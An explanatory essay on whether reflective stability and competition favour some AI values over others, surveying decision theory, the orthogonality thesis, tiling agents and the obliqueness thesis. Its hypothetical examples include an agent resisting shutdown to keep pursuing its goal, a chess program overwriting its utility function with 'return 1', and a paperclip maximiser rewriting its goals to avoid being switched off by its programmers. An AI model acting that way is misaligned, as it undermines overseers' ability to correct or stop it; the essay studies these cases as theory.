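# Does Reflective Stability Favour Some Values Over Others?

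## What reflective stability asks of a set of values

An agent's values are reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep them after examining itself, given the power to change them. The subject belongs to both decision theory, which studies how an agent's preferences and choices should fit together, and AI safety, where it matters because a program may be able to rewrite the code that fixes its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, defines the term more broadly, so that an agent can be stable in any feature of its thinking if, when it can alter its code or build a successor, it will only create agents that share that feature. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, apply the term to safety mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it could.

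If every set of values can meet the demand for reflective stability, reflection leaves an agent with the values it started with, good or bad. But if some values meet it more easily than others, agents that can revise themselves should tend towards those values, whatever their makers intended.

### Goals, lotteries and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Money is not a final goal for someone who wants it only for what it buys. The distinction matters because agents routinely change their means as they learn. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that agents have reason to protect their goals, but he restricts the argument to final goals.

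A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. Most choices lead to outcomes only with some probability, and decision theorists call such an option a lottery. Its expected utility is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Let Amsterdam have utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok must have the same utility as the ticket, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. A ticket with only a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff has expected utility 0.6, so the traveller should choose Bangkok instead. The end points of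 the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4 and the worse ticket is 3.4, and the traveller makes the same choice.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked in 1944 what preferences have to be like for such numbers to exist. Write A ≼ B when the agent likes B at least as much as A, A ~ B when it is indifferent, and {pA, (1−p)B} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise B. Their conditions, the vNM axioms, are these:

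- Completeness. For any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options, though it may find them equally good.
- Transitivity. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Continuity. If A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the slightest risk of it for a modest gain. People who cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note accept a tiny risk of death on just these terms.
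- Independence. If A ≼ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third prize into both options, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks the lotteries by expected utility, and that function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the theorem itself is not in doubt. Philosophers do dispute whether rational agents must obey the axioms, and many deny that they must obey completeness in particular.

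The four conditions apply whatever the options are. Replacing Amsterdam and Cardiff with "a thousand paperclips" and "two thousand paperclips" leaves the arithmetic unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also describes two ways to understand a utility function. One can take utilities as basic and derive preferences from them, or take preferences as basic and use utilities to represent them. On the second view, an agent may have a utility function without storing one anywhere, and changing the function means changing the preferences.

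### Stability as a fixed point

Now let the agent choose its own future utility function. Write EU_U(V) for the expected utility, scored by U, of the future in which the agent acts on V from now on. An agent whose present function is U has no reason to give it up if

EU_U(U) ≥ EU_U(V) for every V that it could adopt.

A fixed point of an operation is something the operation leaves unchanged. A stable U is a fixed point of the operation "pick the best values, judging by the ones you have", because an agent that starts with U picks U. The same U scores both sides of the inequality, so the agent judges a change by its current values, not by how satisfied its new values would make it afterwards.

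Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the usual illustration. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that if he takes it, he will commit murder and more people will die, which he now regards as bad.

The numbers in this example are made up. Let U be minus the number of murders that result from Gandhi's choice. Suppose that if he refuses the pill, there is a 1 per cent chance that he some day loses control and kills one person. If he takes it, there is an 80 per cent chance that he kills ten people and a 20 per cent chance that someone stops him before he kills anyone. Let V be the utility function the pill would give him, which counts each murder as a gain.

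| | Scored by U | Scored by V |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi refuses the pill | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Gandhi takes the pill | −8 | +8 |

The pill scores very well under V, but Gandhi decides by his current utility function. The right-hand column also shows that if he already had V and were offered an antidote, he would compare +8 with +0.01 and refuse it. Both functions are fixed points, since an agent with either one would refuse to switch to the other. Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* uses the same pair of cases, Gandhi and a machine whose only goal is paperclips, to argue that self-improvement will not by itself correct a goal the way it might correct a mistake about physics.

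Gandhi should take the pill if its supplier will reliably prevent twenty murders elsewhere in return, because taking it then scores 20 − 8 = +12 under U. Whether values are stable therefore depends on which changes are on offer and what comes with them. Bostrom lists several realistic versions of this case. An agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will trust it, or might alter its goals because others have preferences about them. It might delete a part of its utility function that is never likely to be useful enough to justify the storage space it takes up. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

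A set of values can also be unstable if it allows ties between possible successors. Yudkowsky's example is a satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it may equally approve of building a maximiser, since that would also clear the threshold. Yudkowsky calls such an agent reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

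In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out what an agent needs to pass the test. Their agents choose, at every step, both an action and the utility function they will have next. They compared three designs. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have by then, so its best plan is to install a function that gives every situation the top score of 1. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present function but predicts its later actions as though it could not change. It is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but predicts that its later self will act on whatever function it then has. They proved that whatever changes a realistic agent makes to itself, its later choices remain optimal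 by its original function, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement.

Their running example is a program that is rewarded for winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1". The hedonistic design makes the replacement. If it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, its total utility will be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum possible. The realistic design keeps its original utility function, because a future self that scores 1 whatever happens will win fewer games.

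The proof assumes that utility does not depend on which modifications the agent makes, and that the environment does not respond to them directly. This excludes cases where a supplier rewards Gandhi for swallowing the pill, or where partners inspect an agent's goals before dealing with it. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, which is a large assumption about any real system. Arbital similarly distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them. It argues that an agent will want them if it cares about consequences and understands its own code, but that having them requires skill at self-modification or enough caution to avoid it.

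### Coherence, goal preservation and survival

Arguments about stability often conflate demands that an agent can meet separately. Steve Omohundro's short conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is an influential example. He imagines a chess-playing robot and argues that it will want to be rational, because irrational preferences waste resources; to preserve its utility function, because it would play less chess if it had another goal; and to protect itself, because it can't play chess if someone switches it off. These are separate arguments, and each has some force for the chess robot.

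Coherence is a relation among an agent's preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis has incoherent preferences and will pay to travel in circles, which is the idea behind the "money pump". Goal preservation is a relation between the goals an agent has now and those it will have later. Omohundro gives an example of a coherent utility function that does not preserve itself. Its value is the total future time for which the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. An agent with this function does best by overwriting it, and can do so without violating any vNM axiom.

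The reverse combination is harder to describe, because the inequality above presupposes a utility function and the traveller with circular preferences has none. That traveller might still refuse every offer to make its preferences non-circular. Showing that it would accept requires a further argument. Omohundro argues that an agent examining its own structure will have an incentive to remove every vulnerability it finds, if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

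Survival is a separate matter from keeping a goal. If anything has to survive, it is the evaluator, the agent or part of an agent that scores outcomes, and either the evaluator or the goal can persist without the other. If Gandhi could prevent ten murders by dying, his death would score higher under U, and he would choose it without any change in his values. Bostrom treats survival and goal preservation under separate headings for much this reason. Because software can copy itself or move to another machine, he regards keeping the goal as the more fundamental motive and the survival of any particular copy as possibly unimportant. The hedonistic chess program, by contrast, loses its original goal when it installs "return 1" but keeps running. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues consider, its only aim is then to survive and go on collecting its score.

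### How a demand can favour a value

A claim that reflective stability favours curiosity over a love of paperclips could mean that no reflectively stable agent could love paperclips. That would have to hold for all possible agents, so a single stable agent that loves paperclips would refute it. Reflective stability excludes Omohundro's self-erasing function in this way.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong forum essay, argues for a more modest claim, that an agent can keep valuing paperclips but is at a disadvantage for doing so. As its understanding of physics changes, the agent must keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new terms, and it must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that value capability directly do not have to do either. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states the strong form of the opposing position, that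 pursuing a goal brings no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it.

How much a handicap hurts an agent depends on the size of the handicap and the kind of contest the agent is in. In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a toy model of two projects racing to take over the world, where luck typically doubles or halves each project's productivity. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still has about a 48 per cent chance of winning. The handicap matters more when there are many competitors, or when the race lasts long enough for luck to average out.

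Disadvantages of this kind are one route to the weakest claim, that paperclip-lovers will be rarer among the agents that actually arise. Unlike exclusion or disadvantage, rarity also depends on how common each value was before any selection took place. Suppose reflection and competition eliminate 55 per cent of paperclip-lovers and only 10 per cent of curious agents, which doubles the ratio of curious agents to paperclip-lovers. If developers build equal numbers of each, curious agents end up outnumbering paperclip-lovers two to one. If developers build ninety-nine paperclip-lovers for every curious agent, about 98 per cent of the survivors still love paperclips after the same selection.

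There are infinitely many possible goals and no single obvious way to weight them, so appealing to "most possible goals" does not help. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* mentions the length of the computer code that an agent requires. On the standard weighting by code length, each extra bit halves the starting probability, so an agent that takes ten more bits to specify starts out about a thousand times less likely. What companies choose to train and what their methods produce give another distribution, which need not resemble that one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers on AI risk for treating an unfriendly machine as likely because it is possible. Anyone who argues that stable agents will be wise or kind could make the same mistake.

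The best-known view is that reflective stability favours no values over others. This fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues instead that reflection and competition pull values towards intelligence and whatever helps an agent persist. Others think the pull is towards morality, or at least away from pointless ends. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, for example, suggests that a vastly more intelligent agent would work out that some things are not worth doing. A last group denies that rationality requires reflective stability at all, so an agent could rationally pursue a goal and still have no reason to make sure it keeps that goal.

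## The view that any goal can be stable

The neutral view starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the slightest ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom does not take sides, because the man could have it and still plan superbly. Bostrom treats moral facts in the same way. Even if they would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be unable to understand them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

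David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, greater knowledge will not by itself give a machine new goals. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough standing desire might override any motivation that came from beliefs, or a very intelligent machine might never form beliefs that can motivate on their own.

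All this concerns which goals and levels of intelligence can occur together. A combination that can occur might still not last once the agent could change itself, and Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid.

### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's Arbital article on the orthogonality thesis distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. A goal is tractable if someone could work out how to achieve it. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not tractable, because nobody could work out how to do it, whatever the reward. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself.

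A paperclip maximiser could satisfy the weak form and fail the strong one. Suppose it could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this blind spot made it worse at reasoning in general. It could still exist, as the weak form requires, but agents without the blind spot could become more intelligent. The weak form also doesn't require a goal to survive reflection, since an agent that couldn't change itself would satisfy it. The neutral view therefore needs the strong form.

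Yudkowsky argues for this view by imagining aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for plans that yield more. They would still grow food in the meantime. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips faces the same questions, so it should be able to answer them at least as well.

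A commenter on the article objects that this example compares how hard goals are to achieve, not how hard they are to hold. The objection seems right, because the hired humans make paperclips for the money. The example therefore does not test whether a mind could think hard about itself and still want paperclips for their own sake.

Yudkowsky uses the argument from instrumental reasoning to answer a different worry, that a paperclip maximiser would lose out to more curious agents because it would never study subjects like electromagnetism. He argues that anyone who raises this worry is claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a competent paperclip maximiser will study it. This reply assumes that the agent can judge how useful an inquiry will be before starting it, which is easier for an ideal reasoner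 than for a limited one.

For ideal reasoners, this view has stronger support than analogy, because one can specify the agent formally. The agent computes the expected utility of every possible policy and follows the best one, whatever utility function it is given. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works in a similar way, with a reward signal as its goal. Any argument that all minds must come to value survival or kindness is therefore wrong about agents like these.

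These formulas need more computing power than their environment contains, and the simplest of them have no options for self-modification. Yudkowsky concedes that the simple formulas alone would leave open whether self-reflection forces a particular utility function on an agent. Later in his article, he discusses designs that can reason about and modify themselves. As of early 2017, the most advanced were reflectively stable, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for a proposition of size n, a proposition of size 10 requires a number of steps with 309 digits. Yudkowsky argues that all these designs leave the choice of utility function free. Someone who thinks that every AI will end up valuing sentient life has to claim that engineers can make such a design efficient at answering "Which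 policies protect all sentient life?" but not "Which policies lead to the most paperclips?"

### What reflection leaves alone

Yudkowsky calls a property of an AI a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom" if it can be set in several ways and the AI would, other things being equal, choose to keep whichever setting it has. Utility functions are the standard case, as Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser illustrate. Decision theories and priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence, seem to qualify too. For example, if an agent's prior lets anyone exploit it by promising vast rewards at tiny odds, it will build successors with the same prior, and they will be just as easy to exploit.

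One objection is that this argument would also make all beliefs equally stable. An agent that thinks the sky is green will not want to become one that thinks it is blue, since it expects the new belief to be false. Arbital answers that an agent which thinks the sky is probably green, but might be blue, has a reason to check a sensor and revise its belief, while keeping the same prior. A paperclip maximiser has no comparable reason to make its desire for paperclips depend on a sensor, because it would not expect this to produce more paperclips. Goals therefore behave like priors rather than ordinary beliefs, unless something counts as evidence about what to want, as defenders of objective morality think something does.

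### Trusting a successor

According to Yudkowsky, the strong form of the thesis would be false if some goals, but not others, posed a special difficulty in computing how to go on pursuing them or what kind of successor would want to pursue them. The definition of a tractable goal doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the search for outward actions that achieve the goal.

There is a known difficulty of roughly this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, goals included, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the basic version the agents rely on proof. An agent takes an action b only if its formal system, T, proves that b leads to its goal, G. Now it considers building a successor with the same system and the same rule. It cannot foresee everything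 the successor will do, so it wants a general guarantee that for any action b:

if T proves "b leads to G", then b leads to G.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T can prove φ itself. The agent therefore gets its guarantee for a particular action only if it can prove that the action leads to G, which requires doing the successor's reasoning in advance. The agent also cannot use a system that proves all its own proofs are sound, because such a system would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" and so, by Löb's theorem, would prove 0 = 1. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can trust only one with a weaker system still.

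Löb's theorem holds for any sentence φ, so the obstacle is the same whether the goal G is "there are a thousand paperclips" or "every sentient being flourishes". But it matters more for goals that reach far into the future, because they depend more on successors. An agent that can finish its task by itself this afternoon never has to trust another agent's proofs, whereas an agent with plans for the next million years almost certainly does.

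The obstacle may also result from relying on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch stability theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning its situation. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and, on heads, asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that follows one of the more common decision theories will refuse once it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to change itself. An updateless agent would pay, so it has no such reason to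 change.

The simplest theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If policies that behave the same outwardly always have the same expected utility, no self-modifying policy can beat all the others. Demski and colleagues call this condition "fairness", and say that any such theorem needs a fairness condition, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for being stable. The proof works for every utility function that meets the condition.

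It rules out a strict preference for change, but not indifference. It also concerns an agent that no one could build, because a real agent has to work things out as it goes. For agents that decide case by case, Demski and colleagues need stronger assumptions. One is that the agent knows how good its next choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of a chess move before finding the move. Another is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation.

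None of this work has found that the goal of making paperclips is especially hard to keep stable. According to Arbital, Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable utility functions can be stable in highly capable systems with limited computing power, though it is not his leading hypothesis. A system that retrains parts of itself has to supervise the retraining, and it may be able to do so only for goals defined directly on its sense data, such as keeping a sensor reading high.

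In the comments, Christiano adds that a mind with many internal processes might need constant effort to suppress those that promote their own spread. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence could save some of that effort. Either difficulty would count against the strong form of the thesis by Yudkowsky's own test, but would not favour kindness. Christiano thinks human values are more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that fail. Yudkowsky gave the thesis a probability of 99 per cent. Christiano thought this much too high, even for a version in which the agent need only be half as efficient as others. He would call that version "very likely".

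### What a denier must hold

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. He defends a restricted claim: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. To deny this, he argues, one must hold that for some goal G:

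- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and vast knowledge of AI.
- A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it.
- The same is true of any alien society.
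- No pattern of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, could produce a highly efficient intelligence that pursues G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, especially the fourth. He says the later ones all derive from the first, so the list is better read as one claim stated in seven ways than as seven separate arguments. A society could be highly motivated to achieve G because someone was threatening it, which is again the difference between pursuing a goal for a reward and wanting it for its own sake. Someone who believes that reflection dissolves certain goals would accept the second and third items, and say that the designers would fail because anything intelligent enough would abandon G.

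Armstrong's discussion of superintelligent machines is closer to this dispute. He argues that if every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals, then designers with other goals, and machines improving themselves, would try to prevent this and all fail, even if they saw it coming. He also asks why their failures should lead to a narrower range of goals rather than a wider one. He admits that the argument is weaker against the more modest claim that some large categories of goals cannot be reached. A selective view of reflective stability requires only this more modest claim.

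Armstrong adds that one could connect an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that answers questions accurately, to an AI of human-level intelligence with goal G. The AI would ask which action best serves G and then take it. Anyone who denies his thesis must therefore hold that no one can build an oracle. The combined system would be powerful, but the part that holds the goal is no more intelligent than a person, so the example does not show that G would survive in a mind that understood itself far better. Armstrong says he is not trying to show that intelligence and goals vary freely over time. His restricted thesis requires only that an agent can have G today, even if it would give G up tomorrow.

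### A goal that its holder would change

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe such an agent, a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it would break the promise once it stopped fearing them. So it rewrites its utility function to weight paperclips and its programmers' desires equally, expecting this to produce more paperclips.

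Suppose, for example, that if the machine keeps its original function, U, it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make a million paperclips and otherwise makes none. If it adopts the mixed function, V, it will certainly survive and make 400,000. Then EU_U(U) = 100,000 and EU_U(V) = 400,000, so U is not a fixed point.

Miller and colleagues argue that the machine may have to replace U, and not just behave as V would recommend, because other agents may be able to read the function itself. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything valuable according to U unless the agent changes U, so that the best behaviour by the standard of U includes getting rid of it.

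Miller and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the "strong" orthogonality thesis, but they use "strong" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that more or less any goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weak thesis, which requires only that each pairing be possible in some environment. For instance, an agent far more powerful than everything around it has no need to change its goals to please anyone.

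A common reply to counterexamples is that the thesis never covered goals that refer to the agent's own algorithm. Arbital excludes goals such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips, because they require a particular way of thinking and not just a result. This exclusion covers Armstrong's agent that wants to be inefficient and Omohundro's self-erasing function, but not the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is only that there be more paperclips. In that example, the other agents care what is in the machine's code.

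Demski and colleagues' fairness condition excludes both kinds of case, and so do the assumptions behind Everitt and colleagues' proof. These exclusions weaken the defence of neutrality, because real agents may well have to deal with others who inspect them.

In the published referee reports on *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, one reviewer points out that an updateless agent could often do without modifying its utility function. It would keep its promise because it would have wanted to commit itself to doing so, and an agent that understood this would probably prefer changing its decision theory to changing its goals. The paper deliberately does not pursue this point. The reviewer's alternative works if the programmers are content with an accurate prediction of what the machine will do, but not against the villain, who objects to U whatever the machine does.

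A villain could threaten any goal, though, Gandhi's as easily as a paperclip maximiser's. The example shows that no goal is stable in every environment, not that some goals are more stable than others. That would require other agents to penalise some goals more than others, which they often would. Programmers, for example, have more to fear from a machine that is indifferent to them than from one that cares about them. Miller and colleagues also expect agents with quite different goals to add similar values to them, such as a strong aversion to breaking promises or giving in to blackmail. If competition is so fierce that the slightest disadvantage is fatal, they think agents might give up almost everything else they value and converge on nearly the same utility function.

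A series of such changes can end badly by the standard of the original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a function that values both products equally. They then meet a more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips by their new standard. The paperclip maximiser has accepted two changes, each an improvement by the values it had at the time, and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first change should have included a rule against any later change that would be a loss under its original function.

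### Possible and likely

Even if the strong form is true, it is only a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. One of the arguments in Arbital illustrates the difference. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky grants that the argument would work equally well for any property. A commenter compares it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that at least one possible mind has the property.

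The thesis also does not require that every design be able to take every goal. AIXI-tl, a computationally limited version of AIXI, can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be hard to adapt it to pursue large diamonds in the outside world. If all the methods open to human engineers had restrictions like this, paperclip maximisers could be possible and still never arise. Yudkowsky calls the claim that almost every feasible method of building AI leads to the same goal "pragmatic inevitability". He rejects it, but showing that a paperclip maximiser is possible is not enough to refute it.

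Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi than one with human-like values. That is a claim about engineering, so evidence for it would have to come from the methods developers use. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams with particular methods, aiming at a narrow target among all possible goals. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

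## The view that reflection and competition pull values in a direction

Paperclip maximisers could be possible but rare, if minds nearly always abandon such goals as they become more intelligent. Some people who expect this argue that thinking itself changes an agent's values. Others argue that agents compete, and that those whose goals serve intelligence win. Only the first argument could apply to an agent with no rivals.

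### Values that shift but do not converge

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the "obliqueness thesis" in 2024, which holds that agents' values change as their intelligence increases but do not all become the same. She rejects both the "orthogonal" view, that an agent can become more intelligent without any tendency for its values to change, and the "diagonal" view, that all agents approach the same values as their intelligence grows. She guesses that the truth lies about three degrees from the diagonal, which would mean a great deal of convergence, though she admits she isn't sure what question she is answering with that number.

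One of Taylor's arguments starts from the premise that no agent in a complex environment can work out the expected utility of every policy. Real agents therefore take shortcuts, and the preferences of weak agents are often inconsistent. Weak agents also lack the concepts that many goals require. A worm with 302 neurons, for example, can avoid heat but cannot want a job, because it has no concept of one. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents will come closer to obeying the vNM axioms, because rivals could use money pumps to exploit inconsistent preferences. If she is right, intelligence and values are correlated.

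The correlation is mainly with the form of an agent's values. Preferences about paperclips can be just as consistent as preferences about happiness, so making them consistent does not turn one kind into the other. But it can change the content of preferences that conflict. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must give up at least one of these preferences, and the axioms do not determine which. Two agents with the same inconsistent preferences could resolve them differently and end up with different goals, as the obliqueness thesis would predict. The argument also depends on money-pump arguments being as strong as Taylor assumes, which many philosophers dispute.

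### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor also argues that the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary, because a change in one can cancel out a change in the other. Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. The numbers are invented.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella if it rains | 8 | 4 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella if it stays dry | 4 | 6 |
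| Utility of leaving the umbrella if it rains | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of leaving the umbrella if it stays dry | 6 | 9 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of leaving the umbrella | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as Anna does, but he gives everything that happens in the rain half as much utility. He thinks dry weather is two thirds as likely, and gives everything that happens in it one and a half times as much. In general, if Anna has probabilities P and utilities U, and Ben has different probabilities P′, they will make the same choices whenever Ben's utility for taking action a in world w is

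U′(a, w) = U(a, w) × P(w)/P′(w).

Multiplying both sides by P′(w) shows that each world contributes the same amount to Ben's expected utility as to Anna's. This works only if both consider the same worlds possible, and if utility can depend on the world as well as on what the agent gets.

New evidence won't separate them either, provided they agree about how reliable it is. Suppose they hear a dry forecast, which is twice as likely on a dry day as on a wet one. Anna's probability of rain falls to 1/7 and Ben's to 1/3, so both now leave the umbrella at home.

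Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too, since an observer could describe the same agent with different combinations of the two. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from computation, because someone could reply that the orthogonality thesis covers values together with one part of an agent's beliefs. The umbrella example supports that reply. The forecast changed what Anna and Ben thought about the weather, but it did not change their utilities or their priors, the probabilities they started with. The example lets an observer offset a difference in utilities with a difference in priors, which Yudkowsky already counts among the things that reflection leaves unchanged.

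The same point applies to Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay people to make paperclips. Taylor observes that the example replaces a strange value with a strange belief, that paperclips will bring a reward. More intelligent people would revise that belief as they learned which aliens were honest and what they would accept as a paperclip. She argues that if the belief is a fair substitute for a final goal, the goal should be open to revision too. But while evidence about the aliens can show that making paperclips will bring no reward, it has no bearing on whether to want paperclips for their own sake.

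Taylor doubts that a real mind divides so neatly into a part that responds to thinking and a part that does not. Her model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a betting market in which a growing number of programs trade on the statements, and a theorem prover settles whatever bets it can. The axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute some statements, and different versions of the market can settle on different probabilities for these. Such statements resemble values in that no amount of reasoning forces agreement about them. But the market has no way to identify them in advance, and it keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit with everything else.

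If a symbol for utility is added to the mathematics of logical induction, the market's judgements about which outcomes are good will change as it runs and become more consistent, but different markets need not end up agreeing. Taylor says this would be easier to reconcile with orthogonality if someone could rebuild logical induction as ordinary probabilistic updating from a fixed starting point, which researchers at her old institute tried and failed to do.

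Whether the market's values have changed depends on how its designers define utility. If they define it as the number of paperclips, the market is only learning how many paperclips each outcome contains. If they leave it almost undefined, thinking makes the definition more specific, but the market had no settled goal to begin with. Human values may be closer to the undefined case. Taylor mentions the philosopher Peter Singer as someone whose values changed through reflection on ethics, and she doubts that the human brain has a separate component for values that such reflection leaves unchanged.

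### When the agent's concepts change

An ontology is a theory of what exists, and a utility function has to be about things in some ontology. Evolution gave people desires for food and social acceptance long before anyone knew about atoms. When an agent adopts a better theory of the world, it must translate its goals into the new terms.

Translating a goal into a new theory is easy if the new theory keeps everything in the old one and adds detail. Taylor compares the harder case to having the wrong map of a house. If the house has more rooms than the map shows, and they connect in different ways, the old map will not fit over an accurate one without some distortion. An agent could look for the translation that distorts its goal least, but it would need a way to measure distortion. Taylor thinks the choice of measure would be one more preference, which rationality could not settle.

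This seems to be her strongest argument, though how much it matters depends on the goal. Quantum mechanics changed what physicists believe paperclips are made of, but people could still tell which objects in a drawer were paperclips. The difficult cases arise once an agent can rearrange matter as it likes and must decide whether a paperclip too small to hold paper counts. Taylor thinks the concept of a paperclip is most natural at around human intelligence and becomes less natural above it.

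Even so, a change in how an agent understands the world does not make different goals alike. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* imagines someone who tries in good faith to keep making diamonds while becoming increasingly intelligent. That person would have to keep deciding what counts as a diamond, but people who started with different goals could still do very different things with the universe.

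Taylor's last main argument concerns symmetry. People who think hard about ethics often come to treat cases alike that they used to treat differently. Someone might believe that they remain the same person because they keep the same atoms, then learn that physics does not distinguish between identical arrangements of atoms, and stop caring which ones they have. Others decide that they have been far too cautious about bets. Taylor says that such views are more common among people who have thought more about the issues, and she finds it hard to explain the change as new information applied to a constant utility function. But people who like these arguments are also more likely to keep reading about them, so selection may explain part of the pattern.

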